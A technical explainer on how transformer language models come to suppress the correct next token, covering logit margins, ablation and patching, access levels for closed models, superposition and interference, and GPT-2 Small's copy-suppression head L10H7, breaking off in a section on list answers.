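# Finding the components that suppress a language model's correct next token when its weights are unavailable

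## How a language model chooses the next token, and what an outsider can see

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Sometimes it picks a wrong token even though one part of the network carries good evidence for the right one, because another part lowers the right token's score, or raises a competitor's, by enough to change the result. Researchers who have the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can examine the computation inside the network. Most users of the largest commercial models can see only what the company's interface returns.

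The target token is the next token that an investigator counts as correct for a given prompt. The rival token is the one to which the model gives a higher probability than the target.

### From a prompt to a score for every token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a series of additions to a running vector. This is the most useful description for finding a component that suppresses the correct next token.

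A tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of Finland is" into tokens, probably five, one per word. The answer, "Helsinki", may take more than one token, and if so the target token is its first piece. The model looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, so it starts with one vector at each of the five positions. Each of these vectors begins that position's residual stream, a running vector to which every later block adds its output. The vector that a component adds is called its write. Because blocks only add, a later block can cancel an earlier write only by adding a vector that points the opposite way.

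Each layer has two blocks. The first, the attention block, consists of several attention heads, the only parts of the model that move information between positions. At the last position, "is", a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position so far, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then transforms the states at those positions with a fixed matrix and adds their weighted sum to the stream at "is". A head that puts most of its weight on "Finland" brings over information that earlier layers added there, such as facts about the country's cities.

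The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each value the non-linear function produces is called a neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the block's write is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's value. An investigator can therefore break the write down by neuron.

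After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the state at "is" alone. It first normalises this state by rescaling it to a standard size. (Some designs also subtract the average of its entries.) The unembedding matrix contains one readout vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of the normalised state with the readout vector for "Helsinki" is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The program takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

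Ferrando and colleagues point out that a single logit means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The meaningful quantity is the margin, which is the target token's logit minus the rival token's. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to the rival's. At a margin of zero the two tokens are equally likely, and at −1 the rival is about 2.7 times as likely as the target.

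### The final state as a sum of writes

Because every block only adds to the stream, the final state is the starting embedding plus all the writes at that position. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits up in the same way. With *x* for the embedding, *w* for the write of component *c*, and *u* for a readout vector:

margin = *x* · (*u*_target − *u*_rival) + Σ_c *w*_c · (*u*_target − *u*_rival)

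A term in this sum is positive, and raises the margin, when the component's write points more towards the target's readout vector than towards the rival's. It is negative, and lowers the margin, when the write points more towards the rival's. A component here is any part of the model whose output an investigator can isolate: a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a feature as defined below.

The table gives invented numbers for two models that both answer "Turku", Finland's former capital.

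| Source | Model A: Helsinki | Model A: Turku | Model B: Helsinki | Model B: Turku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | +6 | +3 | +3 | +4 |
| One MLP block | −2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Everything else | +9 | +9 | +9 | +9 |
| Logit | 13 | 14 | 13 | 14 |

The logits are identical, so for these two tokens an outsider can't distinguish the models by their outputs on this prompt. In model A, the head adds 3 to Helsinki's margin over Turku and the MLP block subtracts 4, leaving a margin of −1. Removing the MLP block's write raises the margin to +3, which makes Helsinki about 20 times as likely as Turku. In model B, no component favours Helsinki. Removing the MLP block's write leaves the margin at −1, and removing the head's write produces a tie.

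The sum counts only the direct effect of each write on the logits. Later blocks also take earlier writes as input, so removing one write usually changes several others. Normalisation adds a smaller complication. Ferrando and colleagues note that it acts like a fixed linear map only if one holds its scale at the value it had in that run, and deleting a write changes the scale. The decomposition therefore describes a completed run, but is not enough on its own to predict what the model would output with a part missing.

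### Missing or outvoted

Models A and B need different repairs. Model B lacks the fact, which further training or text in the prompt could supply. Model A already has the fact, and more training text about Finland might not change the MLP block that outweighs it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest behavioural estimate of something close to the split between these two kinds of error. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper's terms, a model "encodes" a fact if it gives the answer in more than half of its gradable responses when the prompt contains the original passage up to the answer. It "knows" the fact if it passes the same threshold on each of four plain questions, which vary the wording and also ask for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without "thinking"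 (intermediate text before the answer) they failed to recall 25–33%. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly. The paper links encoding failures to remedies such as larger models or broader training data, and recall failures to later training or more computation when the model answers.

That is good evidence that many wrong answers are not due to missing knowledge, but weaker evidence that anything in the model outweighed the right answer. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since encoding requires only one success and knowledge requires four out of four. The Wikipedia passage, about a hundred words long, may also trigger a retrieval that the question alone does not. In that case, no component wrote the right token into the residual stream when the model saw only the question, so there was nothing to suppress.

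Other papers draw similar distinctions from a model's behaviour. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates semantic illusions, which rephrasing corrects, from confabulations, which recur whatever the wording. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examines cases in which a model demonstrably has the correct answer but gives a wrong one to a particular prompt with high certainty. High confidence in a wrong answer is therefore not evidence that the model lacked the correct one. None of these tests examines the network's internals, so they cannot identify which component, if any, caused the error.

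### The basic tools

A feature is a property of the text, such as "is an animal", that the network represents in its internal vectors, called activations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers have not agreed on a definition, but much of the field treats a feature as a direction in activation space. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

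The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional ranking of next tokens at that depth.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with an average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt. If the target token's margin rises, the component was suppressing the target on that prompt, at least relative to the chosen replacement. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from Rai and colleagues, an investigator runs "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is", copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Restoration is the return of the target token, or a rise in its margin, after such an intervention.

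Rai and colleagues recommend measuring these effects by the difference between two logits rather than by the target token's probability. A component that raises both logits equally does not change this difference. They also cite experiments in which measuring probability failed to reveal components that suppress the correct output.

### Five levels of access

Each tool needs something from the model, and what an outsider can get varies a great deal.

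| Level of access | What the investigator can measure | What the investigator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | How often each token turns up over repeated samples; which wordings bring out the target | The prompt, and any sampling settings on offer |
| Token probabilities | The same, plus the margin whenever the interface returns both tokens | The same |
| Recorded activations | Directions and sizes of saved vectors, and which properties of the text they track; token scores only with readout vectors | Nothing in the run, which is over |
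| Live access | Activations on any prompt, and the effect of an edit on the output | The prompt, and activations during the run |
| Weights and gradients | Every write and every readout vector, and how sensitive the margin is to each number in the network | Everything, including the weights |

The first two levels together make up output access. An investigator who sees only text can still estimate a token's probability by sampling the next token many times from the same context and calculating the share of samples in which that token appears. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes this procedure for models that report no probabilities. Unlikely tokens require many samples. If the target has a probability of 1%, it takes about 10,000 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that value. Some interfaces may also remove the least likely tokens before sampling.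 A poster in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that OpenAI had fixed a setting called top_p at 0.98. This would exclude the least likely tokens, which together hold about 2% of the probability and could include a badly suppressed target.

If the provider returns token probabilities, an outsider does not need to estimate them by sampling. Providers usually return them as logarithms (logprobs). Subtracting the rival's logprob from the target's gives the margin, because the softmax total cancels, as long as the provider has not adjusted the figures in some other way. A more common obstacle is that the provider returns logprobs for only a few tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that the model computes a logprob for the whole vocabulary, but some interfaces return only a subset. An example in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* requests the top two,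 so a target in third place would not be returned.

Providers are withdrawing even this level of access for their newest models. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns at most the top 20 logprobs, OpenAI returns none for GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never offered any. The claim about OpenAI seems a little too broad, because a developer in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got logprobs from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The claim about Google may now overstate what is available, since a user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Both of these exceptions come from individual reports, and interfaces change without much notice.

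Recording a model's activations is different from changing them while it runs, even when the same software does both. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for a program that serves language models, has separate functions for saving the internal states of selected layers and for modifying them during generation. Saved states can be used, for example, to calculate the combined write of a layer's attention and MLP blocks by subtracting the state before the layer from the state after it. Isolating a single head requires a more detailed recording. A bigger limitation is that the readout vectors are part of the weights, and without them or a substitute, an investigator can see that a write is large but not which token it favours.

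Researchers already have live access to openly released models without holding the weights. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe a remote service that runs a researcher's edits on its own servers. They call the design suitable for commercial deployment but demonstrate access only to open models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access to weights above access to log-probabilities, and access to log-probabilities above plain querying, because whoever holds the weights can compute everything else. Access to recorded activations does not fit into this ranking. Someone with only an archive of old runs can see internal vectors that an ordinary customer cannot, but cannot try new prompts.

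### What "black-box" means

Papers use "black-box" for several of these levels. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) uses the term most strictly, for access to generated text only. It classifies access to token probabilities as grey-box, as does *OpenHalDet* (2026). *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) defines a black box as an interface that returns a full vector of output probabilities. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) lets its black-box attacker compute the probability of any sequence, but not see weights or hidden states.

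People disagree about whether a model's probabilities count as part of its output. They are what a classifier is built to return, but a chat service returns text, so the probabilities used to choose that text look like part of the model's internals.

In the looser usage, "black-box" means only that the weights are unavailable. *Black Box Few-Shot Adaptation for Vision-Language models* (2023) applies the term to models whose weights are private but whose feature vectors researchers can obtain, for instance from a commercial service that sells them. By that standard, models with recorded activations and models with live access are both black boxes.

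Writers on auditing would use different terms for both of these kinds of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "black-box" only for querying a system and analysing its outputs. They classify partial views of the inside, including neuron activations and sampling probabilities, as grey-box. They also define "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model, including fine-tuning, but cannot copy its parameters. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also classify log-probabilities, logits and the observation of activations as grey-box, and the ability to change internal states as white-box. On their scale, an investigator who can only read activations has the same level of access as one who sees only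 log-probabilities, and an investigator who can edit activations has a higher level, with or without a copy of the weights.

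## What suppression is, and how it differs from interference and ignorance

A component suppresses the target token on a set of prompts if the target would do better against its rival without that component. An investigator can't take a part out of a network without putting something in its place, so the definition also needs a baseline, which is the output that stands in for the component's own:

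suppression by *c* = average over the prompts of [margin with the baseline in place of *c*'s output − margin with *c* intact]

If the result is positive, *c* is a suppressor for that target, rival, prompt set and baseline. Measuring this requires live access or the weights, because the model has to run again with the replacement in place.

The choice of rival matters because a component usually changes many logits at once. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit for "Helsinki" and 2 to the logit for "Turku", and subtracts 1 from the logit for "Stockholm". The head lowers Helsinki's margin over Turku by 1 and raises its margin over Stockholm by 2.

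The baseline can reverse the result too. Suppose an MLP block takes 3 off the margin on an average prompt but only 2 on "The capital of Finland is". Ignoring any effects on later layers, replacing its output with zero raises the margin by 2, so the block counts as a suppressor. Replacing its output with its average lowers the margin by 1, so it doesn't. Both results are correct, because the first compares the block with its absence and the second with its usual behaviour.

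A component can suppress the target without changing the model's answer. If the margin is +3 with the component and would be +4 without it, the component is a suppressor, but the model still predicts the target. Suppression is decisive when the margin is negative with the component and positive without it, as with the MLP block in the invented Model A.

### How a target token loses probability

For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens might give the target a logit of 4, the rival 3 and the third token 0. Raising *e* to each of these gives 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 75.7, so the target's probability is 54.6/75.7, or 0.72. The table shows the effect of changing the logits.

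| Change | Logits | Target | Rival | Third token | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 1 |
| Target lowered by 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.035 | −1 |
| Rival raised by 2 | 4, 5, 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.005 | −1 |
| All logits halved | 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.078 | 0.5 |
| 10 added to every logit | 14, 13, 10 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 1 |

The last row is unchanged because adding a constant *k* to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by *e* to the power *k*, which cancels when each term is divided by the total.

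Lowering the target's logit changes the margin between target and rival exactly as much as raising the rival's logit by the same amount. If the vocabulary had only these two tokens, the resulting probabilities would also be the same. For example, if the target and rival start at (4, 3), lowering the target by 2 gives (2, 3) and raising the rival by 2 gives (4, 5), and adding 2 to both logits in the first pair gives the second. A third token would distinguish the two cases, because it gains probability when the target falls and loses probability when the rival rises. An investigator can also tell which token moved by subtracting the average of all the logits from each one, since moving a single logit by 2 hardly changes an average over tens of thousands of tokens. The results are called centred logits.

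Halving the logits flattens the distribution without changing the order of the tokens. If the target leads, a program that always takes the most probable token will still output it, but one that samples at random will output it 57% of the time instead of 72%. Flattening helps a target that trails another token, because halving a margin of −1 gives −0.5. So a component that flattens the distribution, as some neurons that regulate confidence do, suppresses the target only on prompts where the target leads.

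A component can also lower the margin without writing against the target, by blocking another component that would have supported it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an example in a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. One feature responds to newline characters in computer code and raises the logits of newlines and other whitespace. When the current token is some other whitespace character, attention supplies roughly as much input to the feature as it does for a newline. But those other characters have negative weights into the feature, which raise the amount of attention input it needs to activate, so it responds weakly if at all. If the next token should be a newline, the whitespace character has blocked some of the support for it. The direct terms in the margin sum would not show this effect, because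 it passes through the feature, but rerunning the model with the negative weights removed would.

The remaining possibility is that the model lacks the answer, which is hard to distinguish from suppression. In Model B, the invented network without the fact, removing the attention head raised the margin from −1 to zero. The head therefore meets the definition of a suppressor even though there was no knowledge to suppress, and so will any component that produces a wrong guess. Removing Model A's MLP block leaves a head that puts Helsinki 3 ahead, while removing Model B's head leaves nothing that favours either city. To show that an answer was suppressed and not just missing, an investigator needs to find a component that supported the target as well as one that opposed it.

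Behavioural tests can narrow down a little why a model misses the correct token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the correct answer and checks whether the model completes the rest, which requires only an interface that lets the user write the start of the model's reply. Because a model can turn almost any opening into a plausible answer, the paper also tries incorrect openings of the same answer type and similar prior probability. The supplied token is the target token itself, so a success suggests that the model had stored the rest of the answer and failed to choose that one token. It does not show whether a component pushed the token down or no component pushed it up.

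A right answer also doesn't prove that the model had encoded the fact. Calderon and colleagues include a category for facts that a model doesn't encode but gets right with thinking, perhaps by combining other facts or making an educated guess.

### Interference between overlapping features

A component may lower the target's logit because that is useful in most of the texts where it happens, or it may do so by accident, because the network has packed in more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to study this packing, which they call superposition. A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features, but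 the features then overlap somewhat.

Write *W*_i for the direction of feature *i* and *x*_i for how strongly it is active. The network's vector is the sum of all the *x*_i *W*_i. Taking the dot product with *W*_j, to read off feature *j*, gives

reading of *j* = *x*_j (*W*_j · *W*_j) + Σ_{i≠j} *x*_i (*W*_j · *W*_i)

The second term, interference, is what the other active features add to the reading of *j* because their directions are not at right angles to *j*'s.

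In one of these experiments, the network had five features and two dimensions. When each feature was active only a tenth of the time, the network arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon. If each direction has length one, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and the others −0.81. One active feature therefore produces false readings of 0.31 for two features and −0.81 for the other two. The network's last step sets negative numbers to zero, which removes the −0.81 readings, and subtracting a small constant first removes the 0.31 readings as well. This is why Elhage and colleagues call negative interference "free" when only one feature is active. But if two features with a dot product of −0.81 are both fully active, each reads 0.19, and a constant large enough to remove the false 0.31 readings removes both. Superposition helps only because such features are rarely active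 together.

The same arithmetic applies to tokens, with readout vectors in place of feature directions. A feature with direction *f* and strength *a* directly changes the margin by *a f* · (*u*_target − *u*_rival). In two dimensions, let the readout vector for "Helsinki" be (1, 0) and the one for "Turku" be (0.6, 0.8). Let the feature direction (−0.6, 0.8) represent "this text is in capital letters". Its dot product with Helsinki's vector is −0.6 and with Turku's is 0.28, so at a strength of 2 it reduces Helsinki's margin over Turku by 1.76. A lead of 1 becomes a deficit of 0.76, although capital letters have nothing to do with Finnish cities. Softmax does not discard negative numbers, so the feature's negative contribution to Helsinki lowers its probability.

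*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes more positive overlaps as more harmful because they make an absent feature appear to be present. This definition fits networks trained to reproduce their input, where an absent feature should read zero. For a target token, however, a positive overlap is harmful when it is with the rival's readout vector, and a negative overlap is harmful when it is with the target's own.

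Turner and colleagues found interference of this kind in their trained language model. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token "E" should follow "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight can't have been useful in training, so they attribute it to compression. It lowers the margin of "E" over "utions" more than any other direct weight from "IN" lowers the margin of "E" over the token that weight raises. Yet it hardly affects the output, because other paths lower the logit of "utions" so much that the model had no chance of choosing it. A large effect on the margin matters only if the model might choose the rival token.

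Researchers have not agreed on how to define a weight that has no function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they call very preliminary, propose two definitions of interference. In the first, interference is the difference between a weight in the trained network and the weight that an ideal network without superposition would have. In the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not worsen the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues use the second definition because they can measure it. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), which studies image models, uses a criterion close to the first definition. It counts inhibition as functional if even a network with a separate direction for every feature would need it. The paper notes that no one has such a network to compare with.

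Suppression describes what a component does to one margin on chosen prompts, whereas interference depends on whether an effect has any use over the whole range of text. The negative weights on whitespace suppress newlines but are not interference, because they help the model. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is interference that works against "E". An overlap could also raise the target by accident, which would be interference without suppression.

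Some evidence suggests that interference rarely causes the largest effects. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each of 1,111 sampled weights changed the output and whether it improved predictions. In every group of weights, the most influential helpful weight had at least ten times the influence of any harmful one. Training presumably removes harmful weights once they do enough damage. But a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so a weight that helps overall can still suppress the correct token on a particular prompt. The model also had only one layer and no normalisation, and the measurements take too much compute to repeat on a frontier model.

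In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) intervened on models to test whether overlap changes predictions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, to find pairs of features with unrelated meanings in the small models Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Adding one feature's direction to the model's state shifted the next-token probabilities towards tokens associated with the other feature. The shift grew with the cosine between the two directions (their dot product after scaling both to length one). The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small. When they instead steered with gradients computed from each feature's typical tokens, the shifts were about ten times as large but depended much less on the cosine. So overlap can change a prediction, but the cosine between two learned directions only partly predicts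 by how much. Gong and colleagues also chose the strength of each edit, and an ordinary run may never change a feature that much.

### Predicting errors from angles

If interference causes mistakes in ordinary use, the angles between a model's internal vectors should predict which questions it gets wrong. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Concept Search*, using tasks that combine things a model can do separately. For example, a model may correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but fail on "birthyear of the author of 1984". The researchers recorded residual stream vectors on the separate questions and used only those vectors to predict failure on the combined question.

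Their measure, compositional interference (CI), is an average of absolute cosines. For a set *S* of vectors *a*_i that represent the parts of a question,

CI = max over *i* of (1/|*S*|) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(*a*_i, *a*_j)|

For two vectors, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from 0 when they are perpendicular to 0.5 when they lie along the same line.

They applied it to three tasks. The first was SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", on which they trained small transformers from scratch. The second was two-hop questions like the one about Orwell, restricted to cases where the model answered both parts correctly. The third was recall of facts in ten languages other than English, where they compared the vector for the English version of a question with a set of directions typical of text in the other language.

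They scored the predictions by ranking the questions from highest to lowest CI and computing the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the failures are near the top. A random ranking gets a score equal to the model's failure rate. The table shows selected results, including the weakest.

| Task | Model | Random ranking | Ranking by CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, trained on 4% of commands | Transformer with 12-number vectors | 0.297 | 0.459 |
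| Two-hop questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

On Llama-3.2-3B, CI beat the random ranking in all ten languages. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, it did so in every combination of model and language except Chinese on Qwen, and 18 of those 19 improvements were statistically significant. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which had a lot of Chinese training data, may retrieve some facts in Chinese without going through an English-centred representation.

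The signal is consistent but weak for any single question. On the two-hop task, the correlation between CI and a correct answer was −0.210 for Llama-3.2-3B, so CI accounts for about 4% of the variation. Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.855, but only after grouping questions into bins and averaging, which removes most of the differences between individual questions.

The result also depends on how the data are prepared. Vectors from the same type of prompt cluster together, and Lu and colleagues subtract each cluster's average before computing angles. Without this step, the two-hop correlation changes sign, to +0.178, and the ranking does slightly worse than chance. They reasonably explain that higher CI goes with lower accuracy within each pair of clusters, but pooling the clusters hides this pattern because their typical CI and accuracy differ. Still, they identified the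 clusters for the main experiments by looking at plots, so I put more weight on the tests with OLMo and Qwen, where an algorithm found them.

All of this evidence is correlational, so something else could make the same questions hard and their vectors close. On SCAN, where the training data are fully known, Lu and colleagues compared CI with how often the parts of a command appeared in training, separately and together. CI had the strongest correlation with correctness in 11 of 13 settings. They couldn't run this check on the larger models, whose training data are mostly not public.

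CI also can't identify a suppressor. It counts any wrong answer as a failure without measuring a margin, and the absolute value discards the sign of each cosine, so a high score doesn't show whether the target was lowered or a rival was raised. However, CI needs little access. Recorded activations on the separate questions and a sample of known successes and failures for choosing the layer would be enough. Lu and colleagues tested it only on models with open weights, so its use on a closed model is inferred from these requirements.

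### Hard cases for the definitions

After "The capital of Finland is", both "Helsinki" and "the" are correct next tokens, because the sentence could truthfully continue "the largest city in the country". "Helsinki" is the token the investigator intended. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.60, "Helsinki" 0.30 and "Turku" 0.02. If the rival is "the", the log-probability margin for "Helsinki" is −0.7, and any component that promotes ordinary prose counts as a suppressor. The margin over "Turku" is +2.7, so with that rival the model has made no mistake. An investigator looking for suppressed knowledge should choose a rival that is false, or write a prompt that allows only one answer, such as a question that asks for the city's name alone.

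A component can also work against the correct token on one set of prompts but improve the model overall. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the scores of words the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. In one standard test, a sentence names two people, such as John and Mary, and stops just as Mary gives something to John, so the correct next word is "John". The head reduces the lead of "John" over "Mary", but not enough to change the model's first choice. But on ordinary web text, the repeated word is often wrong. After "All's fair in love and", the head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", it lowers the score of another "Adobe", which makes "passwords" more likely.

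On average over web text, the model predicts better with this head than without it. McDougall and colleagues also found that the head reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most of the other heads increase it. The head suppresses the correct token in the sentences about John and Mary, but deleting it to fix those predictions would make others worse.

The last difficulty is that a model may not use an answer that a researcher can find inside it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from saved activations. *On the Tip of the Tongue* cites several papers in which probes recovered the correct answer while the model's output was wrong. These results don't establish that something suppressed the answer on its way to the output, because the probe may rely on a direction at right angles to the readout vectors of both the target and the rival. If no later component takes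 input from that direction, the information never affected the margin and gave the target no advantage for a suppressor to outweigh.

*Inside-Out* (2025) reports that, in some cases, a model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although it could rank that answer above every incorrect candidate. Ranking is easier than generating because the model is given the answer and only has to check it. *Inside-Out* compares this to people who understand a word but can't retrieve it. The result shows that the model has information about the answer, but not that any component favoured the answer's first token when the model had only the question. Changing the model's internal states and seeing the answer appear is stronger evidence, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* notes that other researchers have done this.

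## Attention heads that lower a token's score

The suppressor that researchers understand best is an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of "love" after "All's fair in love and". GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers call this head L10H7 because it is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero.

### How L10H7 works

McDougall and colleagues call the head's behaviour copy suppression and divide it into three steps:

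1. Earlier parts of the model predict that a word already in the text will come next. By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" points partly towards the readout vector for "love".
2. L10H7 computes its query from this state. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's fixed matrix turns the state at "love" into a vector that points away from the readout vector for "love". The head adds this vector to the stream at "and", and the logit of "love" falls.

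The head attends to a word in the text only if earlier layers also favour it as the next token.

McDougall and colleagues tested the third step using only the weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of" and "the". To test the second step, they used each token's readout vector as a query and compared it with the keys of all the tokens. The best-matching key belonged to the same token 95.7% of the time. GPT-2 Small uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them, so the head might just be matching similar vectors. But the match was much weaker when the query came from the token's input representation, which counts against this explanation.

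The pattern also holds on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. In 78.2% of cases where L10H7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered the most. The token whose score fell the most was often a close variant of the one in the text, such as "prison" after "prisons" or "wrapping" after "Wrap". So L10H7 can suppress a target token that has not appeared in the prompt.

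### What the figure of 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour these steps cover by building a version of L10H7 that could only do copy suppression. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's write that lay along that token's own readout vector, and only if it lowered the token's logit. They also kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the other tokens' contributions with averages.

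They then compared the model's usual next-token distribution *p* with the distribution *q* that it produced with the restricted head, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ_i *p*_i log(*p*_i / *q*_i)

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. For comparison, they calculated the divergence after replacing the head's entire direct write with its average. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

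effect explained = 1 − (average KL with the restricted head / average KL with the head's write averaged out)

The result on OpenWebText was 76.9%. Other measures and other restrictions gave quite different figures.

| What remains of L10H7 | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Restriction on the write only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Restriction on the source tokens only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
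| Both restrictions | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention computed only from the readout vector of each earlier token | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related word forms and fitted corrections for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The net figure lets decreases in loss on some tokens cancel increases on others. By the absolute figure, which prevents this cancellation, copy suppression explains less than half of what the head does. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same two restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many also scored above 50% on KL divergence, although L10H7 scored highest. A score of 50% is therefore not strong evidence of copy suppression.

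The last two rows come from a stricter test in the preprint. McDougall and colleagues recalculated where the head attends, using only how far the stream pointed towards each earlier token's readout vector. This recovered 25% of the effect, so something else in the stream, which they could not identify, also guides the head's attention. Most of the remaining large errors involved capitalised words. The three steps explain what L10H7 writes well, but are less able to explain when it does so.

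All of these tests used the model's weights. The restricted head also requires an investigator to edit the model during a run.

### Negative heads and anti-induction heads

Copy suppression solved an older puzzle. Researchers who studied the sentences about John and Mary had found "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name, "John", to the output. They also found "negative name movers", including L10H7, which consistently worked against it. It was not clear why training would produce heads that oppose the right answer. McDougall and colleagues' explanation is that the name movers predict "John", a word that is already in the sentence, so L10H7 lowers it, as it would lower any other copied word. (Removing the name movers therefore weakens the opposition to "John" as well, which makes ablation results harder to read.)

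McDougall and colleagues gave the same explanation for anti-induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. If "blue lamp" appears in the text and the current token is again "blue", an induction head raises the score of "lamp", while an anti-induction head lowers it. They scored the heads of several model families on both tasks, using repeated sequences of random tokens for anti-induction and sentences with two names for copy suppression. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores correlated strongly, and L10H7 had the highest scores in GPT-2 Small. A researcher who studied only one task might have concluded that these heads specialised in names, or in repeated sequences.

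The 2024 version of the paper also studies Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both contain heads that suppress copying, but each head has a much smaller effect than in GPT-2 Small. In the sentences about two names, McDougall and colleagues found no clear division between heads that raise the right name's score and heads that lower it. They suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour more widely. If so, removing a single head from a large model will usually restore less of a suppressed token's score than it does in GPT-2 Small.

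### Lists without repeats

Newer models suppress copied tokens when they list several answers. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. For China, both models answered Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Yan and Jia kept only lists with three correct answers, and applied the logit lens to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks at each layer.

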